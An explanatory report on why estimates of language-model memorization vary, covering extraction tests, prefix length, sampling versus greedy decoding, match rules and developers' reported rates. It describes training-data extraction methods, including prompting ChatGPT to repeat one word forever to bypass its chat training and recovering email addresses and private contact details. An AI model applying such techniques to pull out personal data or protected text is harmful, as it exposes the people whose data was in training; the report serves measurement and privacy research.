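# Why estimates of how much language models memorize differ so widely

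## What counts as memorization, and how far apart the estimates are

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting it one small piece at a time. Developers train it by running an enormous body of existing text, such as web pages, books and code, through the program and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its predictions fit that text well. Most of what ends up in the parameters is general, such as spelling, grammar and facts that thousands of pages repeat, but some of it is specific. Given the right opening, a model will sometimes reproduce a paragraph from a particular news article or novel word for word.

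That is memorization in the everyday sense. It matters for privacy, since the training text may contain somebody's phone number. It also matters for copyright and for whether a model can reproduce dangerous material from its training text. Published figures for it seem unrelated: 24 snippets in 20 million conversations, 1% of a training set, two thirds of *The Da Vinci Code*. They differ mostly because people measured different things.

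### Tokens, prefixes and suffixes

A language model predicts tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step, the model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. A separate procedure picks one token and adds it to the text, then the process repeats. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay on copyright and memorization, gives the example of "once upon a", after which a model with plenty of fairy tales in its training data will put nearly all the probability on "time". If the procedure always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, a prompt has one fixed answer. Chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, so the same prompt can get different replies.

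The first and largest phase of training produces a base model, which only continues text. Further training turns it into a chatbot such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, which follows instructions and declines some requests. The company that runs the chatbot may also add filters that block certain outputs. Some developers publish their models' parameters, which lets researchers read the probabilities of these open-weight models directly. Outsiders studying ChatGPT mostly have only the text it produces.

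Suppose that the following sentence, invented for the purpose, stood in a model's training data:

> The harbour clock at Wexcombe has run eleven minutes slow since the flood, and the council has twice voted to leave it alone.

To test whether the model has memorized the sentence, a researcher splits it in two. The researcher gives the model the first part, the prefix, "The harbour clock at Wexcombe has run", as a prompt and checks whether it produces the rest, the suffix. This test is called discoverable extraction. Real tests use longer pieces, most often with a suffix of 50 tokens. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) puts that length at about 25 words, or 127 characters, in its data.

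Some of the suffix is easy to predict, since any competent model of English will give "minutes" a high probability after "eleven". But knowing English isn't enough to predict that the clock is eleven minutes slow or that the council votes twice. The suffix's generation probability, which is the chance that a model sampling at random produces all of it, is the product of the individual token probabilities, so differences in those probabilities compound quickly. Fifty tokens at 90% each give about half a percent, while fifty at 10% each give 10⁻⁵⁰.

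### Memorization, extraction and regurgitation

Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2024) surveyed the research in *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* and found no universally accepted definition of memorization. In this report, a model has memorized a training passage if it gives that passage a probability too high for general predictability to explain. Memorization in this sense is a property of the model, set by training, that exists whether or not anyone ever prompts it.

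Extraction is the act of getting a model to output a memorized passage by prompting for it. Regurgitation is output that reproduces training text, whether or not the user wanted it. Someone who repeatedly types the Wexcombe prefix to try to get the council's votes is attempting extraction. If a tourist asks a chatbot about the town and gets the same sentence back, without ever having heard of it, the output is regurgitation. The sentence is stored in the model's parameters even if neither of them ever uses the model.

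The choice of word matters in court because "extraction" and "regurgitation" emphasize users and their prompts, while "memorization" emphasizes how the company trained the model. Cooper and Grimmelmann examined a filing in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, answered a copyright suit. They found "regurgitate" once, variations on "extraction" four times and "memorization" not at all.

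Researchers disagree about whether an output can prove memorization. Cooper and Grimmelmann hold that regurgitation implies memorization, because a long and distinctive passage that was not in the prompt can only have come from the parameters. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) argue in *How much do language models memorize?* that producing a string doesn't prove the model memorized it. A model can output the correct sum of two numbers without having seen that sum, and a user with enough ingenuity can get a model to output almost any string. They propose measuring how much shorter a description of the passage becomes when the model is available, after subtracting the reduction due to general knowledge of the language.

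The objection holds for some outputs. Cooper and Grimmelmann themselves rule out prompts that ask the model to repeat text it has just been given. ChatGPT repeated the opening monologue of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* this way, but it repeated equally well a parody about a "Starlight Diner" that they had written for the test. Outputs can still be evidence, however. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) propose that an output supports a claim of memorization when the model gives the training passage a higher probability than it gives to comparable text it never saw. This rule excludes sums and repeated parodies, because the unseen text scores just as well. This seems the better position, though any such claim is only as good as the text chosen for comparison.

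### Six estimates side by side

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) produced the oldest figure in the table below by reviewing candidate passages from OpenAI's early model GPT-2 by hand, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) later reported a much larger count for the same model in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. The most recent figure is from OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), in a copyright case that news publishers brought. It gives the result of an expert's search through users' conversations.

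| Model and figure | Numerator | Denominator | Year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2: about 600 passages, or 0.00000015% | Training passages recovered and confirmed by hand | The 40-gigabyte training set | 2020 (history) | Carlini and colleagues |
| GPT-J: at least 1% | Training text that the model completes word for word from its true prefix | The whole training set | 2022 (history) | Carlini and colleagues |
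| GPT-2: 165,628 strings | Distinct 50-token strings of training text in the model's outputs | None; a plain count | 2023 (history) | Nasr and colleagues |
| GPT-style models: about 3.6 bits per parameter | Bits of information about random training data | The model's parameters | 2025 | Morris and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 70B: 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* | Characters in passages more probable than any in a matched, unseen book | Characters in the novel | 2026 | Cooper and colleagues |
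| ChatGPT: 24 instances, or 0.00012% | Verbatim matches with the publishers' articles | 20 million user conversations | 2026 | OpenAI |

GPT-J and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B are open-weight models with 6 billion and 70 billion parameters, respectively. The three figures from before 2025 concern models far smaller than today's, so they are not estimates for current systems.

The two counts for GPT-2, 600 and 165,628, come from different searches of the same model. The units also differ. A single 100-token passage contains 51 different 50-token strings, so part of the increase may come from counting shorter pieces of text.

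The GPT-2 percentage also looks doubtful. Six hundred passages of 127 characters each come to about 76,000 characters, and 40 gigabytes of English text hold roughly 40 billion. The share is therefore about 0.0002%, more than a thousand times the published figure. Satvaty and colleagues give a third value, 0.00001%, for the same work. All three figures are lower bounds that depended on how many candidates people had time to check.

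The rest of the table can't be put on one scale because each figure measures something different. The GPT-J figure measures how often a model completes a training passage when given its true beginning. The bits-per-parameter figure measures storage capacity and doesn't by itself show whether a given novel, or any novel, is stored. The figure for *The Da Vinci Code* covers one very popular book. In the same experiment, Cooper and colleagues found effectively no memorization of another novel, *Killer Instinct*.

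The ChatGPT figure instead measures how often certain publishers' articles appeared verbatim in responses to real users' requests. Most people who open a chatbot aren't looking for an old news story, so their conversations enlarge the denominator without testing whether the model has memorized one. A model could have memorized most of a novel without a line of it appearing in 20 million conversations. The 68.5% and the 0.00012% therefore wouldn't contradict each other even if they described the same model.

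### The choices that produce the spread

Seven choices do most of the work.

- A tester who holds the training text can supply a true prefix while an outsider has to fish without one, and the length of the prefix matters as well: Carlini and colleagues got 33% of their test passages out of GPT-J with 50 tokens of prefix and 65% with 450.
- Greedy decoding gives one answer per prompt, whereas random sampling lets the tester try a thousand or a million times, and extra tries can only add successes.
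- The match rule may demand identical text or accept a few edits, and Satvaty and colleagues cite work in which accepting similar text as much as doubled the measured amount.
- It matters which passages go into the test, and the 33% and 65% for GPT-J are so far above the 1% in the table because they come from a sample that Carlini and colleagues had deliberately stocked with heavily repeated text.
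- Repetition in the training data raises the result for any model, since passages that occur hundreds of times there come out far more readily than passages that occur two or three times.
- Without control text that the model never saw, nobody can say how many successes are plain predictability; GPT-2, whose training data came from elsewhere, still completed about 6% of the passages meant for GPT-J and its smaller relatives.
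- Finally there is the denominator, which may be a training set, a single book, a count of parameters or a count of conversations, and which can move a percentage by many orders of magnitude while the model stays the same.

### Why a failed extraction proves little

In these tests, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. If a model produces the Wexcombe suffix and gives far lower probability to similar sentences it never saw, it has memorized that sentence. A model that doesn't produce the suffix may still have memorized it, because the test tried only one prompt and one way of sampling outputs.

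Greedy decoding can miss text that a model would often produce under random sampling. If the model gives "ten" a probability of 50% after "has run" and "eleven" 45%, greedy decoding picks "ten" every time, and the test records a failure. But if the model almost always completes the sentence correctly after "eleven", random sampling would produce the true sentence in nearly half of all tries. A short prefix can also hide memorized text. With 450 tokens of prefix, GPT-J produced many of the passages that Carlini and colleagues could not get from it with 50.

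Extraction can fail in more ways with a chatbot, because refusals and filters can hold back text that the parameters still contain. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to Google Books, which holds complete scans but permanently withholds one page in ten from its search results. Their most telling example is ChatGPT in 2023. OpenAI had claimed that its training kept the chatbot from memorizing, and prompting with true prefixes recovered little. Then researchers asked it to repeat a single word forever. It eventually began to emit other text instead, and the researchers recovered more than ten thousand training passages that had been in the model all along, for about $200. No known method can guarantee that a model has not memorized something in its training data, so we can only be sure it hasn't memorized a text if we know the text was never in that data.

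If 100,000 random samples from one prompt never contain a passage, the probability of generating it from that prompt is very likely below about 3 in 100,000. That limit is useful to someone worried about what an ordinary user will encounter. It is weak evidence about memorization, because a 50-token passage can be far less probable than that and still be far more probable than comparable text the model never saw. Cooper and colleagues estimate that 100,000 tries per passage would almost certainly reproduce 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, while they count 68.5% of the book as memorized.

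## Prompting with training text and prompting without it

Most published memorization rates come from discoverable extraction, which is simple to run for anyone who has a copy of the training data. In the usual version, the tester prompts the model with a 50-token prefix from a training passage and checks whether greedy decoding reproduces the next 50 tokens, the suffix, exactly. The tester does this for thousands of passages and reports the share that succeeded.

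Some evidence supports the choice of 50 tokens. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr and colleagues took news articles newer than a large training dataset and looked for strings that appeared in both. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that length to be safe. But formulaic text, such as a list of consecutive numbers, is easier to predict than news, so a model can still match 50 tokens of it without having memorized them.

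### One model, 1% and 65%

Carlini and colleagues ran this test in 2022 on the four models of the GPT-Neo family, which range from 125 million parameters to 6 billion in the largest, GPT-J. All four were trained on The Pile, a public collection of roughly 800 gigabytes of web pages, books and code. Testing every passage in it would have taken one graphics processor more than 30 years, so they tested samples drawn in two ways.

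In the uniform sample, every passage in The Pile had the same chance of selection. Given a prefix of 950 tokens, GPT-J completed 7% of the sampled passages and the smallest GPT-Neo model completed 4%. GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, completed 2%, although it wasn't trained on The Pile. Carlini and colleagues concluded that at least 1% of The Pile is text that GPT-J can complete but GPT-2 XL can't. The well-known 1% figure therefore leaves out some of the text that any competent model would predict.

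Carlini and colleagues balanced the other sample by repetition, sorting passages by how often each occurs in The Pile and taking 1,000 from every band. One band covers passages that occur six to eight times, and another covers those that occur between 724 and 861 times. A uniform sample of 50,000 passages would contain hardly any text from the upper bands. The 33% and 65% for GPT-J come from the balanced sample, while the uniform one gave 7% even with a prefix of 950 tokens. They built the balanced sample to study trends and attach little importance to the absolute level of memorization in it.

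On the balanced sample, every tenfold increase in parameters added about 19 percentage points to the completion rate. The rate also rose with the logarithms of the prefix length and the number of repetitions, although showing that repetition causes the increase requires models trained for that purpose. Better general prediction doesn't explain the effect of size. GPT-2 XL completed about 6% of the balanced sample, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, and larger GPT-2 models did little better than smaller ones. The effect of size was weaker on the uniform sample, where a nearly fifty-fold increase raised the rate only from 4% to 7%.

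The trend with size also holds only within a family of models. Meta trained its OPT models on a deduplicated dataset that partly overlaps with The Pile. The 66-billion-parameter version completed a smaller share of The Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model, which is about one five-hundredth its size. Carlini and colleagues couldn't tell whether careful curation had reduced memorization or whether small differences in the data had changed which text the model memorized.

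Requiring an identical suffix also produces some odd failures. One conference notice in The Pile breaks off in the middle of a word, at "United Kingdo". The smallest GPT-Neo model reproduced the broken word and passed, while the two largest completed it as "United Kingdom" and failed.

### What a longer prefix adds

A longer prefix helps because it narrows down which text the model is continuing. "The harbour clock at Wexcombe has run" could open a news report or a tourist guide. Another three hundred words from the actual article would rule out most alternatives and raise the probability of the true suffix. But *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) points out that a tester can't extract arbitrary text just by making the prefix long enough. On that view, when longer prefixes extract more of a book, the model had memorized more of it than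 the shorter ones revealed.

Longer prefixes can reveal more memorized text, but they also make text easier to predict. In the uniform sample, GPT-2 XL, which had never trained on the dataset, did nearly twice as well with 950 tokens of prefix as with 50. Improvement with longer prefixes is therefore good evidence of memorization only if it is larger than the improvement for a model that never saw the text.

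Even the longest prefix doesn't extract everything a model has memorized. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) tested 100,000 sequences from the training data of Pythia, another family of open models. Each sequence kept the same 50-token suffix, and only the length of the prefix changed. Longer prefixes extracted more on average, but trying every length extracted clearly more passages than using only 500 tokens, the longest length tested. Some passages came out only with a shorter prefix, so a test with one fixed length misses some memorized text, whatever that length is.

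The tester also has to decide which text to compare the output with. If two software licences share an opening and then differ, a model prompted with the opening of one may continue word for word with the text of the other. The standard test counts that as a failure. When Carlini and colleagues instead searched all of The Pile for the outputs, the success rate for passages repeated 100 times rose from 15.8% to 32.6%. They kept the narrower test for their main results because searching the whole dataset took far more computing.

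The gap is wider in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026), which covers three newer open models, the largest being OLMo 3 32B from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers prompted the models with the first 50 tokens of 1,000 documents from each training corpus, sampled ten outputs per prompt and searched the full corpus for matches to each output. The true continuation appeared in only 1.0% to 2.2% of outputs, but 9.0% to 13.6% contained a string of at least 50 tokens from somewhere in the training data. Part of the difference arises because outputs were up to 256 tokens long and a match could start anywhere in them.

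### Extraction without training text

Someone without the training data has to find prompts that make the model produce memorized text, and then tell that text apart from the rest of its output.

In 2020, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated 600,000 samples of 256 tokens each from GPT-2 for *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. A third of the samples had no prompt, a third had no prompt but more randomness in the opening tokens, and a third continued 5 to 10 tokens of ordinary web text. They then ranked the samples by six measures designed to pick out memorized text. One of the more successful measures compared the probability GPT-2 gave a text with how far a file-compression program could shrink it. A text that is highly probable but hard to compress is a good candidate for memorization, because simple repetition within the text can't explain its high probability.

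They picked 1,800 candidates from the top of these rankings, only 0.3% of what they had generated. They searched for each one on the web and had OpenAI check them against the training data. About a third (604) turned out to be training text, and with the best combination of prompt and ranking, the share was 67%. The largest groups were news (109 passages) and log files (79), and 16 passages contained contact details of private individuals.

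Three years later, Nasr and colleagues investigated why such attempts had recovered so little when true prefixes recovered around 1% of a training set. True prefixes might be much better prompts, or the earlier attempts might have produced plenty of training text but nobody had been able to confirm it.

To find out, they used nine open models whose training data is public. They prompted each model with random five-token snippets from Wikipedia until it had produced a billion tokens, then searched its training data for the output. They searched with a suffix array, an index that lists the text starting at every position of a dataset in dictionary order. Each model produced between 365,000 and 2.9 million distinct 50-token strings of training text.

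For models with secret training data, including GPT-2, they merged four public datasets into a nine-terabyte index of web text and searched that. Training text missing from the index goes uncounted, so these results are lower bounds and hard to compare across models. For example, Mistral 7B yielded 1.3 million distinct memorized strings, while Falcon 7B, a model of the same size, yielded only 100,000. A real difference in memorization is a more likely explanation than a closer match between the index and Mistral's training data, because the index contained a large part of Falcon's.

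Nasr and colleagues concluded that the second explanation was mostly right and checking had been the bottleneck. The GPT-2 count rose from 604 passages to 165,628 strings, which supports this, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The later search generated about six and a half times as much text and counted overlapping strings separately. Neither difference seems large enough to account for a 270-fold increase.

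### Estimating what has not come out yet

All these counts depend on how much text the researchers generated. After a billion tokens, Pythia 1.4B had produced more distinct memorized strings than GPT-J, 811,000 against 591,000. With much more output the order reversed, because Pythia increasingly repeated itself while GPT-J kept producing new strings. The ranking of models by how much they have memorized can therefore change with the amount of text generated.

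Nasr and colleagues wanted to estimate how many memorized strings a model would output if they could keep prompting it forever. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch and mark *N* fish, later catch *K* more, and find that *L* of those are marked. If every fish is equally easy to catch, the lake holds about *NK/L* fish. Memorized strings are far from equally likely to appear, since a model may output a common licence thousands of times more often than somebody's address. The formula would therefore give a total that is far too low.

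Good-Turing estimation doesn't assume that all memorized strings are equally likely to appear. In its basic form, the probability that the next memorized string will be new is about *n*₁/*N*, where *N* is now the number of memorized strings output so far, counting repeats, and *n*₁ is the number that have appeared exactly once. If a model has produced 1,000 memorized strings and 300 of them have appeared only once, the next one has about a 30% chance of being new. If almost every string has appeared several times, few new ones remain. Nasr and colleagues used a smoothed version of the formula. They drew a simulated next string from the estimated probabilities, updated the counts, and repeated this many times to project the total number of distinct memorized strings.

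Nasr and colleagues projected about 692,000 memorized strings for GPT-2, four times the number they found. For GPT-J, they projected 3.6 million distinct strings from a billion tokens of output, but found over 30 million when they generated 500 times as much text. The method gives a low estimate when there is too little output, because the counts then carry little information about the rarer strings that have not yet appeared. It did better than the alternatives they tried, but its results are still lower bounds.

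### Both methods on the same model

The most informative comparison uses both methods on GPT-J. Nasr and colleagues took passages that the 2022 study had tested with true prefixes and checked which of them also appeared in several hundred billion tokens that GPT-J had generated without being prompted with training text. Of the 16,647 passages, GPT-J produced 1,799 with both methods, 3,211 only with the true prefix, 618 only without it, and 11,019 with neither. It produced 30% of the passages when given a true prefix, far above 1%, probably because the set again contained a lot of repeated text.

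Extraction without training text thus recovered a little over a third of what prompting with true prefixes did. That is a lot for prompts made of random Wikipedia snippets, although it took an enormous amount of output. Nasr and colleagues describe discoverable extraction as an upper bound on what an attacker can get, but here it missed 618 passages, or 11% of all passages extracted by either method. They suspect that greedy decoding is the reason.

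Discoverable extraction gives a lower bound on how much of the tested text a model has memorized. Only someone who has that text can run it, such as the developer, researchers with public training data, or a novelist with her own book. Extraction without training text gives a lower bound on how much an outsider can recover. Anyone who can query the model can try it, but confirming the results is harder. Building and searching the nine-terabyte index took three weeks on a very large server, and without such an index even the best ranking for GPT-2 was wrong a third of the time.

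Both methods work best on base models, since chatbot training can hide memorized text without removing it, as it did in ChatGPT.

Barmina and colleagues found that an empty prompt can draw out more training text than a true prefix. When OLMo 3 started from an empty prompt, 41.4% of its outputs contained a training string of 50 tokens or more, about four times the rate with true prefixes. Most of these strings were coding exercises and other code. A likely reason is that a randomly chosen document is usually one the model hasn't memorized, whereas a model with no prompt tends to produce high-probability text, which often occurs many times in the training data. Repetition doesn't fully explain the difference, though. For Comma, a smaller model in the same experiment, the empty prompt still did slightly better when they counted only strings that occur once in the corpus, 6.6% against 5.1%.

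The three models produced such a string much less often when prompted with everyday sentences that don't occur in the training data. Only 0.4% to 0.9% of those outputs contained one.

### The rates that developers report

Google has published the most consistent series of tests. *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) covers a family of open-weight models, and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) covers the company's main commercial models. Both papers measure discoverable extraction with a 50-token prefix and a 50-token suffix. They count identical suffixes separately from near-verbatim ones, which have an edit distance of no more than 10%. Both report much lower rates than for Google's earlier models, but they show the rates only as bars on a logarithmic chart, without exact percentages.

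Even a very low rate can mean a lot of memorized text. The largest Gemma 3 model was trained on 14 trillion tokens. If it could complete one in every 100,000 sampled passages, and the sample represented the whole training set, the passages it could complete would total about 140 million tokens across that set.

Google's rates are roughly comparable with one another because the lengths and the match rule stayed the same. But the training data changed from model to model, so a lower rate may reflect cleaner data as much as a model less prone to memorizing. The researchers also spread their samples evenly across collections of text. If that means equal numbers from large and small collections, the result isn't the rate for the training set as a whole. They also don't describe a control run on text the models had never seen.

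One of Google's findings about model size does not fit well with the older work. The Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters had nearly the same memorization rate, and only the 1-billion-parameter model had a lower one. Perhaps the effect of size is hard to detect at such low rates. Gemma 3 models also learn partly from the predictions of another model, which might weaken the effect.

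*VaultGemma* (2025) describes a 1-billion-parameter model that Google trained with differential privacy, a method that adds noise during training and mathematically limits how much any one training example can affect the model. The same test on about a million passages detected no memorization, although the model used the older architecture and training recipe of Gemma 2, which had a detectable rate. If the passages were a random sample, finding no memorization in a million of them implies a true rate below about 3 in a million for this test. This is the strongest result in the series, but the model is less capable than comparable ones trained without differential privacy. The method also gives little protection to text that recurs in a great many training examples, as Carlini and colleagues note.

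Other developers used different tests. *Apertus* (2025), on a family of open models from Switzerland, describes how the developers planted books from Project Gutenberg in the training data and later tried to recover them. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) covers a model for European languages, and *Mimir* (2026) covers a small model with fewer than 2 billion parameters. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) presents a collection of Portuguese web pages and tests memorization in AMALIA, a model further trained on those pages.

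| Report | Test passages | Prompt | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemma 3 Technical Report* | A large sample, size not given | 50 tokens | Next 50 tokens identical, or within 10% in edits | Chart only; near-verbatim matches about 24 times as common as verbatim ones |
| *Gemini 2.5* | Over 700,000 documents | 50 tokens | The same | Chart only |
| *VaultGemma* | About 1 million samples | 50 tokens | The same | None detected |
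| *Apertus* | Planted Gutenberg texts | 500 tokens | Word overlap with the next 500 tokens, from 0 to 1 | About 0.18, as for unrelated Gutenberg texts |
| *TildeOpen LLM* | 965 documents | Half of the document | Overlap of short character and word sequences | Little overlap on average |
| *Mimir* | Documents in four categories of data | Targeted prefixes | An identical string of 50 tokens or more | 0.00022% to 0.015% of documents |
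| *Fine PT-PT Web* | 1,000 prompts per model | Text from a document | Number of opening words that match | Six or fewer in over 99% of samples |

There is no way to convert an overlap score of 0.18 into a percentage of passages extracted, and an average can hide a few passages that were reproduced word for word. Unlike the Google tests, the *Apertus* experiment included a comparison with unrelated text. The planted books scored no higher than that text, however often they had occurred in training, which is good evidence that the developers' precautions worked for those books. The developers had trained the models to skip some tokens of each passage, so that no model learned a long run of text without gaps.

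*TildeOpen LLM* does report exceptions to its averages. The documents with high overlap included material from European legal and medicines databases that had recurred in training, as well as web boilerplate that the model reproduced verbatim.

The percentages for *Mimir* count documents in collections made largely of synthetic text and instructions for training assistants, so they aren't directly comparable with the 1% for GPT-J. In a second audit, the developers found coherent prose from the training data in 0.000045% of cases. Each case was one evaluation of the model on an input, so this figure has a different denominator from the other two.

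The Portuguese test used only 1,000 prompts, which is too few to support firm conclusions. If over 99% of outputs match for six words or fewer, just under 1% could still match for much longer, and 1% is the rate that made GPT-J a standard example of memorization. AMALIA scored about the same as EuroLLM, the model it started from, which suggests that the extra training on Portuguese pages added little memorization. But an increase of one passage in a thousand would raise the expected number of successes by only one, which the test could easily miss.

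## How outputs are sampled and how closely they must match

Most of the tests described so far take one greedy output per prompt and count it only if it is identical to the true suffix. Such a test takes little compute and is easy to repeat, but it ignores near matches and other outputs the model could produce. Relaxing either requirement can multiply the measured memorization rate for the same model and passages.

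### From one answer to a probability

For a prefix *c* and a suffix of 50 tokens, *x*₁ to *x*₅₀, the generation probability *p* multiplies the probabilities of the tokens, each given everything before it:

*p* = Pr(*x*₁ | *c*) × Pr(*x*₂ | *c*, *x*₁) × … × Pr(*x*₅₀ | *c*, *x*₁, …, *x*₄₉)

The tester can compute this without generating any text. A language model makes a prediction at every position of its input, so the tester feeds it the whole training passage, prefix and suffix together, and records the probability it gave to each of the 50 suffix tokens. Multiplying these probabilities gives *p*. Researchers call this teacher forcing, because the model always continues from the true text, even where it would have picked a different token. The method takes one pass through the model, so it needs no more computation than a greedy test, but it requires access to the token probabilities.

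If each try succeeds with probability *p*, then *n* independent tries all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

In the earlier Wexcombe example, greedy decoding scores zero because the model gives "ten" a probability of 0.50 and "eleven" only 0.45. If every token after "eleven" is certain, the model generates the true suffix with probability 0.45, and the chance that at least one of six random samples recovers it is 1 − 0.55⁶, or about 97%.

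The same formula gives the number of tries that a tester needs for any required chance of success:

| Generation probability | Tries for a 50% chance | Tries for a 95% chance | Tries for a 99.9% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 2 | 6 | 12 |
| 0.162 | 4 | 17 | 40 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 299 | 688 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 2,995 | 6,905 |

The second row describes a real passage that Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues tested on Pythia 12B in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024). Each of the first 36 tokens of the true suffix was the model's top choice, but the 37th was its second choice, so greedy decoding picked a different token there and diverged from the training text. Given the true text before it, every later token was again the top choice, so random sampling produced the whole suffix in 16.2% of tries. The greedy output differed from the true suffix by 13.6%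 of its characters, so it would not have counted as a match even under a rule allowing 10% in edits.

### How much greedy decoding misses

Hayes and colleagues ran the comparison on 10,000 passages from the Enron emails, which are part of The Pile. They used top-*k* sampling with *k* = 40, which discards all but the 40 most probable tokens at each step and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Greedy decoding extracted 1.3% of the passages from Pythia 2.8B and 3.07% from Pythia 12B. With unlimited tries, the rates rose to 9.04% and 16.07%.

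Those maximum rates need careful interpretation because, given unlimited tries, top-*k* sampling will eventually produce any suffix whose tokens all rank in the top 40, however improbable the whole suffix is. Some of these suffixes are just ordinary email prose. Limiting the number of tries and adding a control gives a better estimate of the undercount. Hayes and colleagues found that Pythia 2.8B had at least a 90% chance of producing 4.4% of the training passages within 500,000 tries, compared with 0.3% of emails from a collection it hadn't seen. Greedy decoding had found less than a third as many training passages.

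Greedy tests can also overstate what a user will see. If the true token had a probability of 60% at each of 50 steps, greedy decoding would reproduce the whole suffix every time, whereas random sampling would produce it about once in 120 billion tries. For Pythia 2.8B, sampling matched the greedy extraction rate only after 17 tries per passage when a passage counted as extracted if it had a 50% chance of appearing at least once, and after 169 tries when the required chance was 99.9%. Both results correspond to a probability of about 4% per try, so greedy decoding could reproduce roughly as many passages as had a probability above 4%.

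The choice of decoding can change which of two models appears to memorize more. Pythia 1B had a higher extraction rate under greedy decoding than GPT-Neo 1.3B, a model of similar size that also trained on The Pile. When Hayes and colleagues compared them with the same number of tries and the same required chance of success, GPT-Neo had the higher rate in every comparison. Greedy decoding also undercounted by more for larger models and for text repeated more often in the training data, which are the cases where models memorize most.

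The lowest probability that should count depends on what the passage contains, and Hayes and colleagues decline to set a general threshold. Someone guessing a credit card number can check each guess elsewhere, so one success in 1,000 tries may be enough to do harm, while the same rate for a stock phrase hardly matters. For copyrighted text, *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) treats one success in 1,000 tries as strong evidence of memorization. It also notes that, for many works, a model may produce hundreds of non-verbatim outputs for each verbatim output of 50 tokens.

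### Why decoding once seemed not to matter

In their 2022 study of GPT-Neo, Carlini and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that the choice of decoding method had little effect on their results. They compared greedy decoding with beam search, which follows many partial continuations at once and returns the most probable complete one it finds. Following 100 continuations raised the extraction rate by just under 2 percentage points on average, and by 5.6 points at most.

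The two findings are compatible because beam search still returns only one output per prompt. Greedy decoding picks the most probable next token without looking ahead, and beam search can correct for this. It would probably have recovered the Pythia passage, since the true suffix was more probable overall than the greedy output. But if the true suffix has a probability of 5% and another continuation has 6%, beam search returns the other continuation and the test records a failure, even though random sampling would produce the true suffix about once in 20 tries.

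Carlini and colleagues didn't test random sampling. They reasoned that it makes text more novel, while they were looking for memorized text. That is sensible if the tester samples only once, but it isn't a good argument if the tester can sample a thousand times or compute the probability of the memorized text directly.

### Models that fill in blanks

Sampling matters in a different way for diffusion language models. They start with a stretch of blanks and fill them in over several steps, in an order that can vary, rather than writing from left to right. The user can choose the number of steps, and with fewer steps the model fills more blanks at each step.

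Filling several blanks at once makes exact recovery harder. Suppose two blanks should read either "eleven minutes" or "ten seconds", with equal probability. A model that fills the first blank and then uses that word to choose the second produces "eleven minutes" half the time. A model that fills both at once chooses each word independently, so it produces "eleven minutes" only a quarter of the time and sometimes produces "ten minutes" instead.

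Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*, proved a general version of this. If correct context never makes the remaining true tokens less probable, splitting the same filling order into finer steps can't lower the probability of exact recovery. They then trained LLaDA-8B, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on the Enron emails and tried to recover 3,000 email addresses from the 100 tokens before each one. An address counted as recovered if the model had at least a 50% chance of producing it at least once in 10,000 tries. Nine addresses qualified when the model filled all the blanks in one step, and 179 when it filled them one at a time.

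*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) reports the same effect for LLaDA and another diffusion model, Dream. More steps raised the extraction rate, while a higher temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, lowered it.

Diffusion models may also memorize less, but that is harder to establish. Luo and colleagues trained a diffusion model and an ordinary left-to-right model, each with 1.1 billion parameters, on the same data and with the same amount of computing. The diffusion model yielded at most 16 of the 3,000 addresses, and the ordinary one yielded 213. But the test supplies a prefix and checks whether the model continues it correctly, which matches the way an ordinary model trains. Luo and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the gap. A diffusion model might reproduce more if it were given the text on both sides of the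 missing passage.

### How long a match has to be

The length of the match a tester requires has a large effect on the count, because the probability of generating a sequence is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For a suffix to have a generation probability of 0.001, its tokens must have an average probability (geometric mean) of 0.50 if it is 10 tokens long, 0.87 if it is 50, and 0.93 if it is 100. A model that gives each true token a probability of 0.87 will produce the next 10 tokens in about a quarter of tries, the next 50 in about one in a thousand, and the next 100 in about one in a million.

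Short matches are also the easiest for a model to produce without having memorized anything. *Memorization or Lucky Guesses* (2026) tested GPT-4 and another model on short excerpts from thousands of Dutch news articles, and needed a baseline of articles published after training to interpret the matches. The clearest evidence of memorization came from phrases that a particular publication repeats, such as its editorial boilerplate.

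*LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization* (Chen and Shokri, 2026) keeps the suffix short, at 10 tokens, but replaces the pass-or-fail result with a count of the true tokens that are not the model's top choice. The Wexcombe suffix in the example above would score one, because only "eleven" is the model's second choice rather than its first. A greedy exact-match test requires a score of zero, and Chen and Shokri find that about 90% of training sequences fail it. They call these sequences partially memorized.

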